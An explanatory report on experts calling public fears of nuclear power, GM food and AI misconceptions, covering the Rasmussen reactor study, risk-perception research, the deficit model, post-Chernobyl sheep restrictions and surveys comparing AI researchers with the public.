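# When experts called public fears of technology misconceptions: nuclear power, GM food, social media and AI

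## What does it mean to call a public fear a misconception?

Experts have often replied to public fears of new technologies by calling them misconceptions, meaning false beliefs that come from ignorance and that the facts would correct. Physicists and regulators said this about nuclear power, plant scientists about genetically modified food, some psychologists about social media, and, from the 1960s on, computer scientists about artificial intelligence. In this report, a dismissal is a public claim by an expert or official that such a fear is mistaken, exaggerated or ignorant. Some dismissals have held up well, but later events undercut others, in one case within six weeks.

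The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is a well-known dismissal of public fear. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a person living near an American reactor had a one in five billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any one year. It put the yearly chance of death at one in two million from lightning and one in 4,000 from cars. The team added that the consequences of an accident would be "smaller than people have been led to believe".

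Even if Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of a reactor accident correctly, someone who lived near a reactor could object to it without getting the arithmetic wrong. She might have doubted that the team had thought of every way a reactor can fail, and the team conceded that it could not prove it had. She might have distrusted the company that ran the plant, or thought that nobody had the right to put it there without asking her. The team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

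### Two meanings of risk

Engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its size. If they multiply the two, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a thousand people is as large a risk as one certain death. In ordinary speech, the word also covers who bears the danger, who chose it, and whether the people in charge deserve trust.

The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this difference in *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*. The review's best-known experiment comes from *Rating the Risks*, an earlier paper by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. They asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, including handguns and home appliances. Each participant gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant the participant judged an item 20 times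 as risky.

Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power first in a list of dangers. Members of a business club ranked it eighth, and experts on risk ranked it twentieth. But the experts rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as more dangerous than the lay groups did, so they were not simply less worried in general.

To explain the scores, the three researchers looked for technical estimates of yearly deaths and found them for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings matched these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded the experts meant yearly deaths by risk. Lay ratings matched them only moderately. The groups then scored every item on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it inspires dread. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end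 of the scale on all nine. Lay people tended to judge an item riskier if it inspired more dread or if a mishap was more likely to kill, while the experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

Many of these qualities are related. For example, people tend to think they know and control the risks they choose. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many related ratings, reduced the nine qualities to two dimensions. Slovic's 1987 review uses a similar pair. The first, dread, combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

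The two sides used one word in two ways, but they also disagreed about the facts. The researchers asked people how many deaths they expected from each technology in an average year, and how many times more in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers that came to more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter reached 100,000 or more. Rasmussen's team had estimated 3,300 deaths for the worst accident it considered. That figure covered only deaths soon after the accident, which narrows the gap, but a factual disagreement remains that an appeal to values can't resolve.

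Slovic found "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes and argued that experts rely on mental shortcuts too. The science writer Anita Makri, explaining his work in Undark, warns that respecting the public's view of a risk does not mean saying the public is right.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the assumption that people fear or distrust a technology because they know too little about it, so teaching them the facts will win their support. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research* (PUS means "public understanding of science"), summarize it with the slogan "the more you know, the more you love it".

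Critics usually blame the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* for the idea that public fears come from ignorance. The 1985 report, by a committee of Britain's national academy of science chaired by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, partly supports that criticism. The committee complained that some of the public seemed to want nuclear plants free from risk, when "there is no such thing as a zero risk". It accepted that beliefs about the power of large organisations might play a part, but attributed much of this attitude to the false impression that science can deliver absolute safety and to ignorance of how risks compare. However, it also denied that better understanding would lead people to the "right" decisions, and wrote that whether an end justifies its means is for society as a whole to decide.

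Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the label to a draft paper that the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in May 1988. She found little in the Bodmer report to match the model, and the Bodmer committee's view was milder. An article that Wynne published that year with Robin Millar illustrates the model with a book by the physicist J. H. Fremlin, who thought that public worry about energy supplies was "not due to public stupidity, but to ignorance", which he thought the media fed.

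The critique reached a wider audience in 1991, and one of the critics had sat on Bodmer's committee. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, reported on the research programme that followed the 1985 report and concluded that a "simple 'deficit' model" could not explain its results. People did not passively accept what experts told them, and how far they believed a source depended strongly on what they thought its interests were. In the same journal issue, Wynne (1991), in *Knowledges in Context*, asked where and why people seek scientific advice, and how they fit it to what they already know from everyday life.

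Neither finding shows that ignorance is harmless. British adults answered about eleven of twenty questions correctly on a quiz with questions as basic as whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and Ziman called the result very distressing. Bauer and colleagues add that the critics went too far when they came to treat every survey of public knowledge as a tool of the deficit model. The Royal Society, revisiting the Bodmer report in 2026, nonetheless dates a shift in British official opinion to a House of Lords report of 2000 that criticised the deficit model and called for dialogue. Surveys and experiments can test the separate question of whether knowledge reduces fear.

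### Splitting a fear into claims

"Nuclear power is dangerous" sounds like one belief, but it usually holds several, and they fail or succeed in different ways.

Part of a public fear is a factual prediction, such as that reactors will melt down and kill people nearby. Enough data on harm can show that the prediction is false.

Another part is a judgement of the institutions in charge, such as the suspicion that a company will cut corners and that officials will cover for it. The relevant evidence is what the institution knew, what it disclosed, and how fast it corrected its errors. Death counts do not settle the question, because a company can hide a leak that hurt nobody, and a disaster can happen under an honest regulator.

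The remaining part of a fear is a view of what is acceptable. Someone may hold that no one should impose even a tiny chance of catastrophe on a town that did not choose it. This view cannot be a misconception, because it is not a factual claim, but it can be based on one. Rasmussen's team explained that a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because only 3 to 5 percent of its fuel is the kind of uranium that weapons need. A person who opposes reactors because she expects such an explosion is mistaken, and may change her mind when she learns this. If she accepts the correction and still objects, her objection is no longer based on that mistake.

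Four verdicts are enough for claims of this sort, based on the evidence available by December 2026. A claim is *borne out* if the harm or misconduct happened on roughly the scale people feared. It is *partly* borne out if the harm was smaller than predicted, affected fewer people or came about in a different way. It is *not borne out* if the harm has not appeared, although the technology has been around long enough, and among enough people, for it to show. It is *open* if the evidence is too thin or too contested to judge. Views about what is acceptable always stay open, because evidence cannot settle them.

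### Reasonable at the time, or right in the end

Whether a fear proved justified doesn't settle whether experts were reasonable to dismiss it. A gambler who says that two dice will not come up double six is being reasonable, though he will be wrong on average once in 36 throws. Similarly, experts who deal in small probabilities can dismiss a fear on sound evidence and still turn out to be wrong, or dismiss it carelessly and turn out to be right by luck. False reassurance is a statement that something is safe, made with more certainty than the evidence allowed, whether or not harm followed.

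A clean safety record is also weak evidence about the chance of a rare accident. By 1975 commercial reactors of the type that Rasmussen's team studied had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. The team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. If the true chance had been a hundred times greater, one in 200, there would still have been about a 37% chance of a clean run that long, since (1 − 1/200)^200 is about 0.37. The record was therefore too short to rule out the higher figure, and the estimate's reliability depended on the team's analysis of how pumps, valves and operators fail.

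Officials had once been frank about this uncertainty. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, described the probability of a major accident in 1957 as "exceedingly low", but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" its exact size. That dismissal is hard to fault because it gave both the commission's opinion and the limits of its knowledge.

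Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether an expert was justified in calling a fear a misconception. Once people know an outcome, it seems more predictable than it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. The same reassurance can look reckless after an accident and wise after thirty years without one. Avoiding this bias requires establishing what evidence the speaker had, what other evidence existed that nobody consulted, and how certain the speaker claimed to be.

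### An example: fallout on the hill farms

In May 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor accident, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air over the uplands of Britain. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes what happened to the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and assured people that the ban would last about three weeks. Three weeks later it made the ban indefinite.

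People who feared the Chernobyl fallout in May 1986 might have meant several things. Some may have been predicting that it would contaminate British livestock and hurt farms, and that prediction was correct. The Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* put the restrictions at around 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, and the last controls ended only on 1 June 2012. Farmers could sell contaminated animals if they marked them, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear, and sold them at a large profit.

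A different prediction was that the lamb would harm people who ate it. The agency surveyed sheep in the summers of 2010 and 2011, calculated the radiation dose to someone who eats a great deal of lamb, and judged the risk very low. The fear was not borne out for that meat. The answer is less clear for the lamb of 1986, because the controls kept the most contaminated animals off the market and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

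The farmers' judgement of the institutions was partly right. Many told Wynne's team that the scientists were arrogant and would not listen, and the scientists' conduct supports this. When they spread a mineral on fenced hillside plots to see whether it would lock up the caesium, farmers warned that sheep used to open fells would lose condition behind fences and ruin the trial. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Some farmers also accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to be rid of hill farming. Wynne's account does not support that accusation, since he describes an unwitting error.

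Wynne interviewed the farmers after the forecasts had failed, so hindsight may have coloured their memories. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that used the sheep study as a model, criticised the approach. It called the results "hardly surprising" and took them to show that local people had great difficulty with science and distrusted experts. But the main charge against the scientists does not depend on the interviews, because the Food Standards Agency also gives peaty soil as the reason caesium kept passing into the grass.

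Whether hill farmers should have to bear the cost of an accident at a distant reactor is a question of acceptability, which can't be answered with facts about caesium.

The three-week forecast was wrong because the scientists based it on alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The hills are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and cycles from soil to grass to sheep and back. Researchers had studied that peat only for physical properties such as erosion, not for how caesium behaves in it chemically. In June 1986, then, the scientists could not have known the correct answer, but they could have known that this research was missing. A forecast of "about three weeks, if peat behaves like clay, which nobody has checked" would have been reasonable, though mistaken. The farmers got the forecast without that condition, which made it false reassurance, and it would have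 been so even if the peat had held the caesium.

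## Do people fear a technology because they know too little about it?

Lack of knowledge is part of the reason. People who know more about science tend to view it a little more favourably, and in one experiment, teaching students how genetically modified (GM) food works made them view it more favourably. But the link between knowledge and attitudes is weak, and close to zero for some of the most disputed technologies.

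If the deficit model is right, people who understand a technology should fear it less than people who don't. Surveys can check this, but they can't show that knowledge itself reduces fear, because an interest in science might lead someone both to learn about a technology and to like it. To test whether knowledge reduces fear, researchers have to teach people about the technology and see whether their attitudes change.

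### Does knowledge go with approval?

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It uses raw survey data from 193 national samples in 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004, instead of published papers, because journals tend to favour studies that find an effect.

Respondents in every sample had taken a short quiz in which they judged whether statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made" were true or false. They had also answered questions about their attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good, or how dangerous nuclear power stations are. For each sample, Allum's team calculated how well quiz scores predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and level of education.

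On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz held views 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. A standard deviation measures how far people typically fall from the average, so this is a tiny difference. If attitudes follow a bell curve and two people are one standard deviation apart in knowledge, the better-informed one would have the more favourable view about 52% of the time, against 50% if knowledge and attitudes were unrelated.

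The link varied by subject. Quiz scores predicted attitudes to science in general more strongly than the average, at 0.14, and attitudes to nuclear power about as strongly. They were almost unrelated to attitudes to GM food. People who knew more were slightly less favourable to environmental science, perhaps with good reason. One question asked whether modern science will solve environmental problems with little change to the way people live, and a well-informed person could reasonably doubt that.

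When the quiz tested biology and genetics instead of general science, a link with attitudes to GM food reappeared. Allum and colleagues describe this link as similar in strength to the general one, but the coefficients in their model add up to about 0.07, which is half as strong. Knowledge of the relevant subject seems to matter more than general knowledge of science, though it still doesn't matter much.

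Other researchers had criticised the quizzes as unreliable and too easy. A noisy measure makes any link look weaker than it is, so the true correlation is probably somewhat above 0.08. To check whether surveys they had missed could have misled them, Allum's team added 200 invented results that showed no link. The average fell to 0.05 but remained statistically significant. They did not claim that knowledge causes approval.

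Three of the four researchers later repeated the exercise on a larger scale. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. People who knew more about science were more positive about it in every country except Morocco, and the link was 0.158 after adjustment for income, education and other differences. However, the knowledge score was based on three questions, one of which was whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. This score can separate people who have encountered modern science from those who haven't, but it can't show whether understanding a nuclear reactor makes people less afraid of it.

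Sturgis and colleagues also cite studies that found otherwise. In one, people who knew more about the science behind biofuels saw more risk in them. In others, knowledge was associated with approval in the population as a whole but not among conservatives or religious people.

### Opponents who overrate what they know

*Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known evidence for the deficit model. In the study, 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food and their concern about it on seven-point scales, then rated how well they understood it. Finally, they judged 15 statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". A confident right answer earned three points and a confident wrong one lost three, so scores could range from −45 to 45.

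The most extreme opponents scored lowest on the quiz and rated their own understanding highest. Each extra point of opposition went with a score 1.35 points lower, or about eight points lower between the mildest and the most extreme opponents. Over the same range, self-ratings rose by about a point and a half out of seven.

The pattern was less clear elsewhere. In samples of about 500 people each from the United States, France and Germany, strong opponents rated their own knowledge higher in all three countries, but they scored clearly lower on the knowledge test only in the United States. Fernbach's team suspects that the French and German samples missed a real difference, because in a 2005 European survey stronger opponents scored significantly lower in 20 of 25 countries. The team also repeated its first study with climate change as the topic and found no significant link between what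 people knew and how far they departed from the scientific consensus. They think people follow their political side on a question that divides the parties, whatever they know about it.

*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, a 2023 paper on a survey of British adults, reports that people with strong views of genetics, whether positive or negative, were more confident that they understood it. This confidence was justified only among the most enthusiastic.

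A survey taken at one moment can't show whether ignorance made people oppose GM food or whether the opposition came first. Someone who already dislikes GM food might read a lot of campaign material and come away feeling well informed.

### Does teaching change minds?

In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) tested whether knowledge of GM food changes attitudes towards it. They followed 231 American undergraduates for five weeks and taught some of them the basic science of genetic modification, using materials that a biology professor had checked. Students who learned the science became more positive about GM food and more willing to eat it. This is better evidence for the deficit model than any survey, because the researchers changed what students knew and then saw the students' attitudes change.

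According to the University of Rochester, where the lead researcher worked, 68% of the students who took the lessons said they would definitely eat GM food, but only 40% had a positive attitude towards it and only 22% did not see it as risky. These figures do not measure how much the lessons changed students' views, but they show that many students still lacked a positive attitude after five weeks of instruction. Some may have been happy to eat GM food while still having doubts about the industry that makes it.

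Another reason for caution is that students who spend five weeks on a researcher's materials may guess which answers the researcher hopes for. They are also younger and more used to being taught than most of the public, and they did not have to hear the other side's case at the same time, as voters in a real controversy would.

Teaching also seems to change beliefs more easily than behaviour. *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication*, a philosophical critique by Wang, cites studies in which people who learned that alcohol causes cancer changed their beliefs but not how much they drank. Similarly, information about vaccine safety does not always lead more people to get vaccinated. These studies concern habits and decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of whether facts can calm a fear.

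### Objections that a quiz doesn't measure

Wynne, the critic of the deficit model who studied the Cumbrian farmers, wrote in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006) that he had always taken gaps in people's scientific knowledge for granted, since everyone has them, including scientists. He objected to officials using these gaps to explain why people opposed nuclear power, pesticides or GM crops.

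He traced the habit to the arguments over nuclear power in the 1970s. Scientists calculated the chance that a plant's routine radiation releases would kill someone, found it smaller than the risk of driving a car, and concluded that the public was exaggerating. The calculation left out many things that worried people, including long-lived waste, uranium mining, the spread of plutonium and nuclear weapons, and threats to civil liberties. It also covered one plant at a time, but people also wanted to know how many more would follow.

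Claire Marris, Wynne and colleagues looked for the same habit in the dispute over GM crops. They ran focus groups in five European countries and, in 2001, listed the myths that officials held about the public, including the belief that people opposed GM crops because they knew too little about the science.

Officials had some reason to think people feared GM food because they knew too little about it. In surveys from the 1990s, more than 30% of Europeans appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes. Wynne replied that the policy question had always been about more than safety. It included whether a country should grow GM crops and on what conditions, and knowing that all tomatoes have genes doesn't answer that.

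He also argued that officials kept giving up the deficit model and bringing it back in another form. When facts failed to win people over, officials decided that the public lacked trust, hadn't heard about the benefits, or didn't understand that science can never promise zero risk. The Royal Society's 1985 committee had made that last complaint about nuclear power. Each time, they blamed the public and did not have to ask whether their institutions' own conduct had caused the mistrust.

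A survey by Fernbach's team weakens Wynne's case. If people opposed GM food mainly on political or moral grounds, their quiz scores would hardly matter, so the team asked 537 Americans for their main reason. Food safety or health was the answer for 73%, and extreme opponents were more likely to give it than moderate ones. Most of these people therefore held a belief that evidence could correct. But the options did not include distrust of the companies or regulators, so the answers can't show how many people thought the food unsafe because they didn't believe whoever had tested it.

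Wynne argued that the public was alienated from science mainly because scientific institutions failed to examine themselves. He relied on history and argument, not measurement, which give much stronger support for the claim that institutions contribute to alienation than for the claim that they are its main cause.

The Cumbrian sheep farmers are his strongest example, because there it was the experts who lacked knowledge. Wang quotes Wynne's account that the farmers saw the government's scientists as "evidently ignorant of local farming realities". A lesson in radiation science in June 1986 would have taught the farmers the same reasoning that produced the wrong three-week forecast. The case shows that experts, as well as the public, can lack relevant knowledge, but one case can't show how often lay people know something that experts have missed.

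### What AI researchers think of the public

Wang cites a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which 84% of respondents called the public's lack of scientific knowledge a major problem for science. A scientist can hold this view without accepting the deficit model, which also assumes that better information would win the public's support.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), a report by University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation on a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, found that they "tend to have a 'deficit model' of the public". The researchers also wanted to involve the public once a technology exists, not while people are still deciding what to build.

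*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the same survey. Similar numbers of university and company researchers agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are the best placed to understand them. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. When asked what worried them most about AI, 5.4% of those who answered named the public's misunderstanding of it. One worried that people did not understand that AI was "a fancy description of various statistical methods".

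The survey shows that many AI researchers doubt the public's understanding of AI, but not that they all regard people's fears as exaggerated. Some worried most about blind trust or careless use (3%), or about people relying on AI too much or using it where it makes no sense (3.3%). These researchers may think the public trusts AI too much and would be more afraid if it were better informed.

The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and kept the questionnaire open for a month from 20 June 2024. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4.3% of the people invited.

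The 4,260 respondents chose to answer and were not a random sample of AI researchers, so the survey's percentages could be off by more than the one or two points expected from a random sample of that size. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be typical. Researchers with no interest in what society thinks of AI probably deleted the email, which could make the profession look more socially concerned than it is. The sample also leans towards universities and research organisations, where 77% of respondents worked. If it had included more company researchers, a larger share would probably have agreed that the public worries too much.

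### The gap between experts and the public on AI

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions for AI researchers from surveys of the British public so that they could compare the answers. Of the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or match its risks, compared with 57% of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The gap was wider on whether AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. Among the public, 36% did not think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

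The public and the researchers agreed much more about the harms. Both groups most often picked the same three from a list: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. This counts against the idea that public unease comes from ignorance, since uninformed people would presumably fear things that experts know to be harmless. The public did expect less benefit than the researchers, however. The agreement is partly due to the list, because neither group had to think of the harms itself. The comparison is also rough, as it compares researchers from 92 countries in 2024 with the public of one country in 2023, though the team found that researchers in Britain did not answer very differently from the rest.

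Experts also weigh risks differently from the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as AI that makes medical diagnoses or decides legal cases. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgements. Better information might narrow the disagreement about how risky a scenario is, but it would not necessarily change how much risk should count against benefit, which is partly a matter of values.

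The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, made a similar comparison in 2025. It surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among people who had published on AI. The experts were more optimistic than the public about what AI would do for medicine, education and the economy, but both groups wanted more regulation. The experts who agreed to take part may not be typical of the field, and those who work in the United States may see AI differently from those elsewhere.

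The size of the gap between experts and the public depends heavily on who answers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public and found that 83% of the public, but only 46% of the practitioners, thought AI was having a negative effect on society. In the University College London survey, only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The questions differ, and Loakman and Lin collected their answers a year later, but recruitment probably explains much of the difference between the practitioners and the researchers. Loakman and Lin used university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's questionnaires, all of which attract people who already have opinions about AI. They also excluded anyone who claimed to be a practitioner but rated their own knowledge of AI below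 three out of five, though the opponents of GM food show that such ratings can be a poor measure of actual knowledge.

Even so, about 30% of the public respondents in that survey worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of other members of the public. With only about 60 people in that group, the survey could have missed a modest difference. Loakman and Lin end by calling for the public to become better informed about AI and for practitioners to engage more with people outside the industry. Even researchers who study the disagreement, then, still assume, as the deficit model does, that part of the problem is a lack of information.

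Some studies compare the public with experts who aren't a sample of any larger group. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 330 American adults with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the people on the list stressed regulation. Moreira and colleagues suggest that talk of regulation may draw attention away from an interest in profiting from AI, but their comparison can't establish a motive. *Time*'s editors chose the 100, who include chief executives and artists, and its reporters tailored each interview to the person's achievements, whereas the members of the public answered the researchers' own questions on a website. Part of the difference may come from what each group was asked.

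The fear of losing control does seem less prominent among AI researchers. Only 3.4% of the University College London respondents named existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe) as their greatest worry, and 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control. O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure as a correction to the public debate. But the question asked for a single worry, so a researcher who put misinformation first could still think that extinction deserves serious attention.

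### Concern has grown as AI has spread

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest in a series of surveys that began in 2021. In June 2026, 52% of the 3,488 American adults surveyed were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, half the 2021 share. Almost all of the rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience, and the share has barely changed since.

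Adults under 30 are the exception. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, although most of them say they use chatbots. If people feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, concern should have fallen in a group that uses it so widely. But people can use a chatbot without understanding it, and young people have particular reasons to worry. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% now.

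Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel that is meant to represent all American adults. People who agree to join may differ from those who refuse, but if that difference stays about the same from year to year, it distorts the measured level of concern more than the change over time. The trend is therefore more reliable than most of the comparisons between experts and the public.

Studies conflict on whether people who know more about AI see less risk in it. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and a 2020 study in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it. Both results make sense if people who learn about AI find out both what it does well and how it fails. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, fits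 this explanation. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Like the University College London team, Bao's team heard from only about 8% of the scientists it approached.

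## Were people wrong to fear reactor accidents?

Reactors have melted down more often than American regulators predicted in the 1970s, but no meltdown has killed thousands of people at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 1979 the commission no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, and a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted.

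### Why regulators turned to probabilities

Until the mid-1960s, American nuclear engineers counted on the containment, the thick and nearly airtight building around a reactor, to hold whatever an accident released. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, writes in an article for the American Nuclear Society that in 1966 engineers realised the fuel of a large new reactor might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after their joke that the fuel would keep going to China. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that they could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was so improbable that reactors still counted as safe.

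Nobody knew how improbable a major accident was. In the 1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission had only a few years of operating data, and could conclude only that the chance was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. General Electric later put the chance of one dangerous failure, a reactor not shutting down when it should, at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, thought this was "nonsense", and other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

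The Atomic Energy Commission also had a publicity problem. In 1957 its scientists had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, and an update in the 1960s raised this to perhaps 45,000. The commission released the update only in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. Its general manager hoped that Rasmussen's study would "bury" the 1957 report. Commissioner James Ramey preferred comparing reactor accidents with everyday risks to estimating how many people an accident might kill. He joked about the estimates, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," and added a section of comparisons that became the study's executive summary.

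### From small failures to a melted core

Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the chance of a meltdown from past cases, because no commercial reactor of the kind it studied had ever melted down. Instead, it estimated how often pumps, valves and the people who look after them fail, and worked out which combinations of failures would melt the core.

It used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a small pipe break that lets cooling water escape, and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency cooling starts, and so on. Some paths end with a safe reactor and others with a melted core. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system, such as the emergency cooling, to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event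 trees.

If a system fails only when several independent parts all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several rare failures would be enough, the analyst adds the probabilities. For example, a plant's steam turbine could fly apart and throw heavy pieces at the reactor. The team put the chance of this at one in 10,000 per year, the chance that a piece would hit the containment wall at 0.24, and the chance that it would break through at 0.5. Multiplying the three gives about one in 83,000 per year. A second concrete wall would probably stop the piece, so the team treated the danger as negligible.

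The team examined thousands of possible accident paths, added up the probabilities of those that melted the core, and got one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It was almost certain that the true figure was no higher than three in 10,000. Both numbers were far above the one in a million that experts had often quoted. The team also found that the sudden break of a very large pipe, the accident designers had studied most, was about a tenth as likely to melt a core as small leaks and ordinary disturbances that escalated.

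Multiplying probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Three independent failures with a one in 100 chance each will coincide one time in a million, but if one fire would cause all three, they will coincide at least as often as that fire breaks out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In March 1975, seven months before the team published its final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged the cables of safety systems meant to back each other up, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping those cables apart. The staff had to improvise to save the reactor.

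The team considered earthquakes, floods and tidal waves, and judged that they added almost nothing to the risk. It dismissed waves because a coastal plant has to withstand the largest ones its designers expect, but that reasoning holds only if the designers don't underestimate them.

### How the team got one in five billion

The executive summary turned these results into simple comparisons. The best known was that someone living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The team had estimated an average of 0.00003 deaths per reactor per year across all possible accidents, from harmless to catastrophic. For 100 reactors, that is 0.003 deaths a year, and dividing by the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor gives one in five billion.

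An average like this doesn't describe any actual year, because almost every year would bring no deaths and a very rare one might bring thousands. The team acknowledged in the main report that such an average has real meaning only for events that happen many times, but thought it still had some value for comparison.

The summary also estimated that events such as fires, explosions and plane crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. The estimated chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths was one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people in the United States.

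All these comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. In the main report the team also estimated deaths from cancer, which after the worst accident could reach 1,500 a year, mostly between ten and forty years later. That comes to about 45,000 deaths over those thirty years, compared with 3,300 early ones, so the charts left out more than nine-tenths of the deaths in the worst case. The team noted in a footnote that the charts covered only early deaths. It explained that it had no figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of accident, and that the extra cancers would be hard to notice among the 17,000 cancer deaths expected in the same population every year. Both points are fair, but the charts alone would have misled readers about how many people the worst accident could kill.

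### The Lewis review

Rasmussen's team circulated a draft in 1974 and received about 90 letters containing more than 1,800 pages of comments. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final version, it told the press that the team had considered every comment carefully, and its chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive". Critics disagreed, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). After Morris Udall, a senior congressman, complained about the executive summary, the commission asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The group included both earlier critics and defenders of the study.

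The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that Rasmussen's staff had evaded or ignored some good criticism. Reviewers had often asked the staff to label the charts "early fatalities", but the staff neither did so nor replied. One company that reviewed the draft listed 45 deficiencies and said that 34 remained in the final report. Lewis's group did not endorse that count point by point, but it found similar problems when it checked some of the staff's replies itself. To defend fault trees, the staff had cited 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the real one, but these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, where the failure rate of one well-known part determines the result. The staff had also told critics that radioactive strontium in a small river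 would stay well below the legal limit. Using the staff's own numbers, Lewis's group found that it would exceed the limit tenfold.

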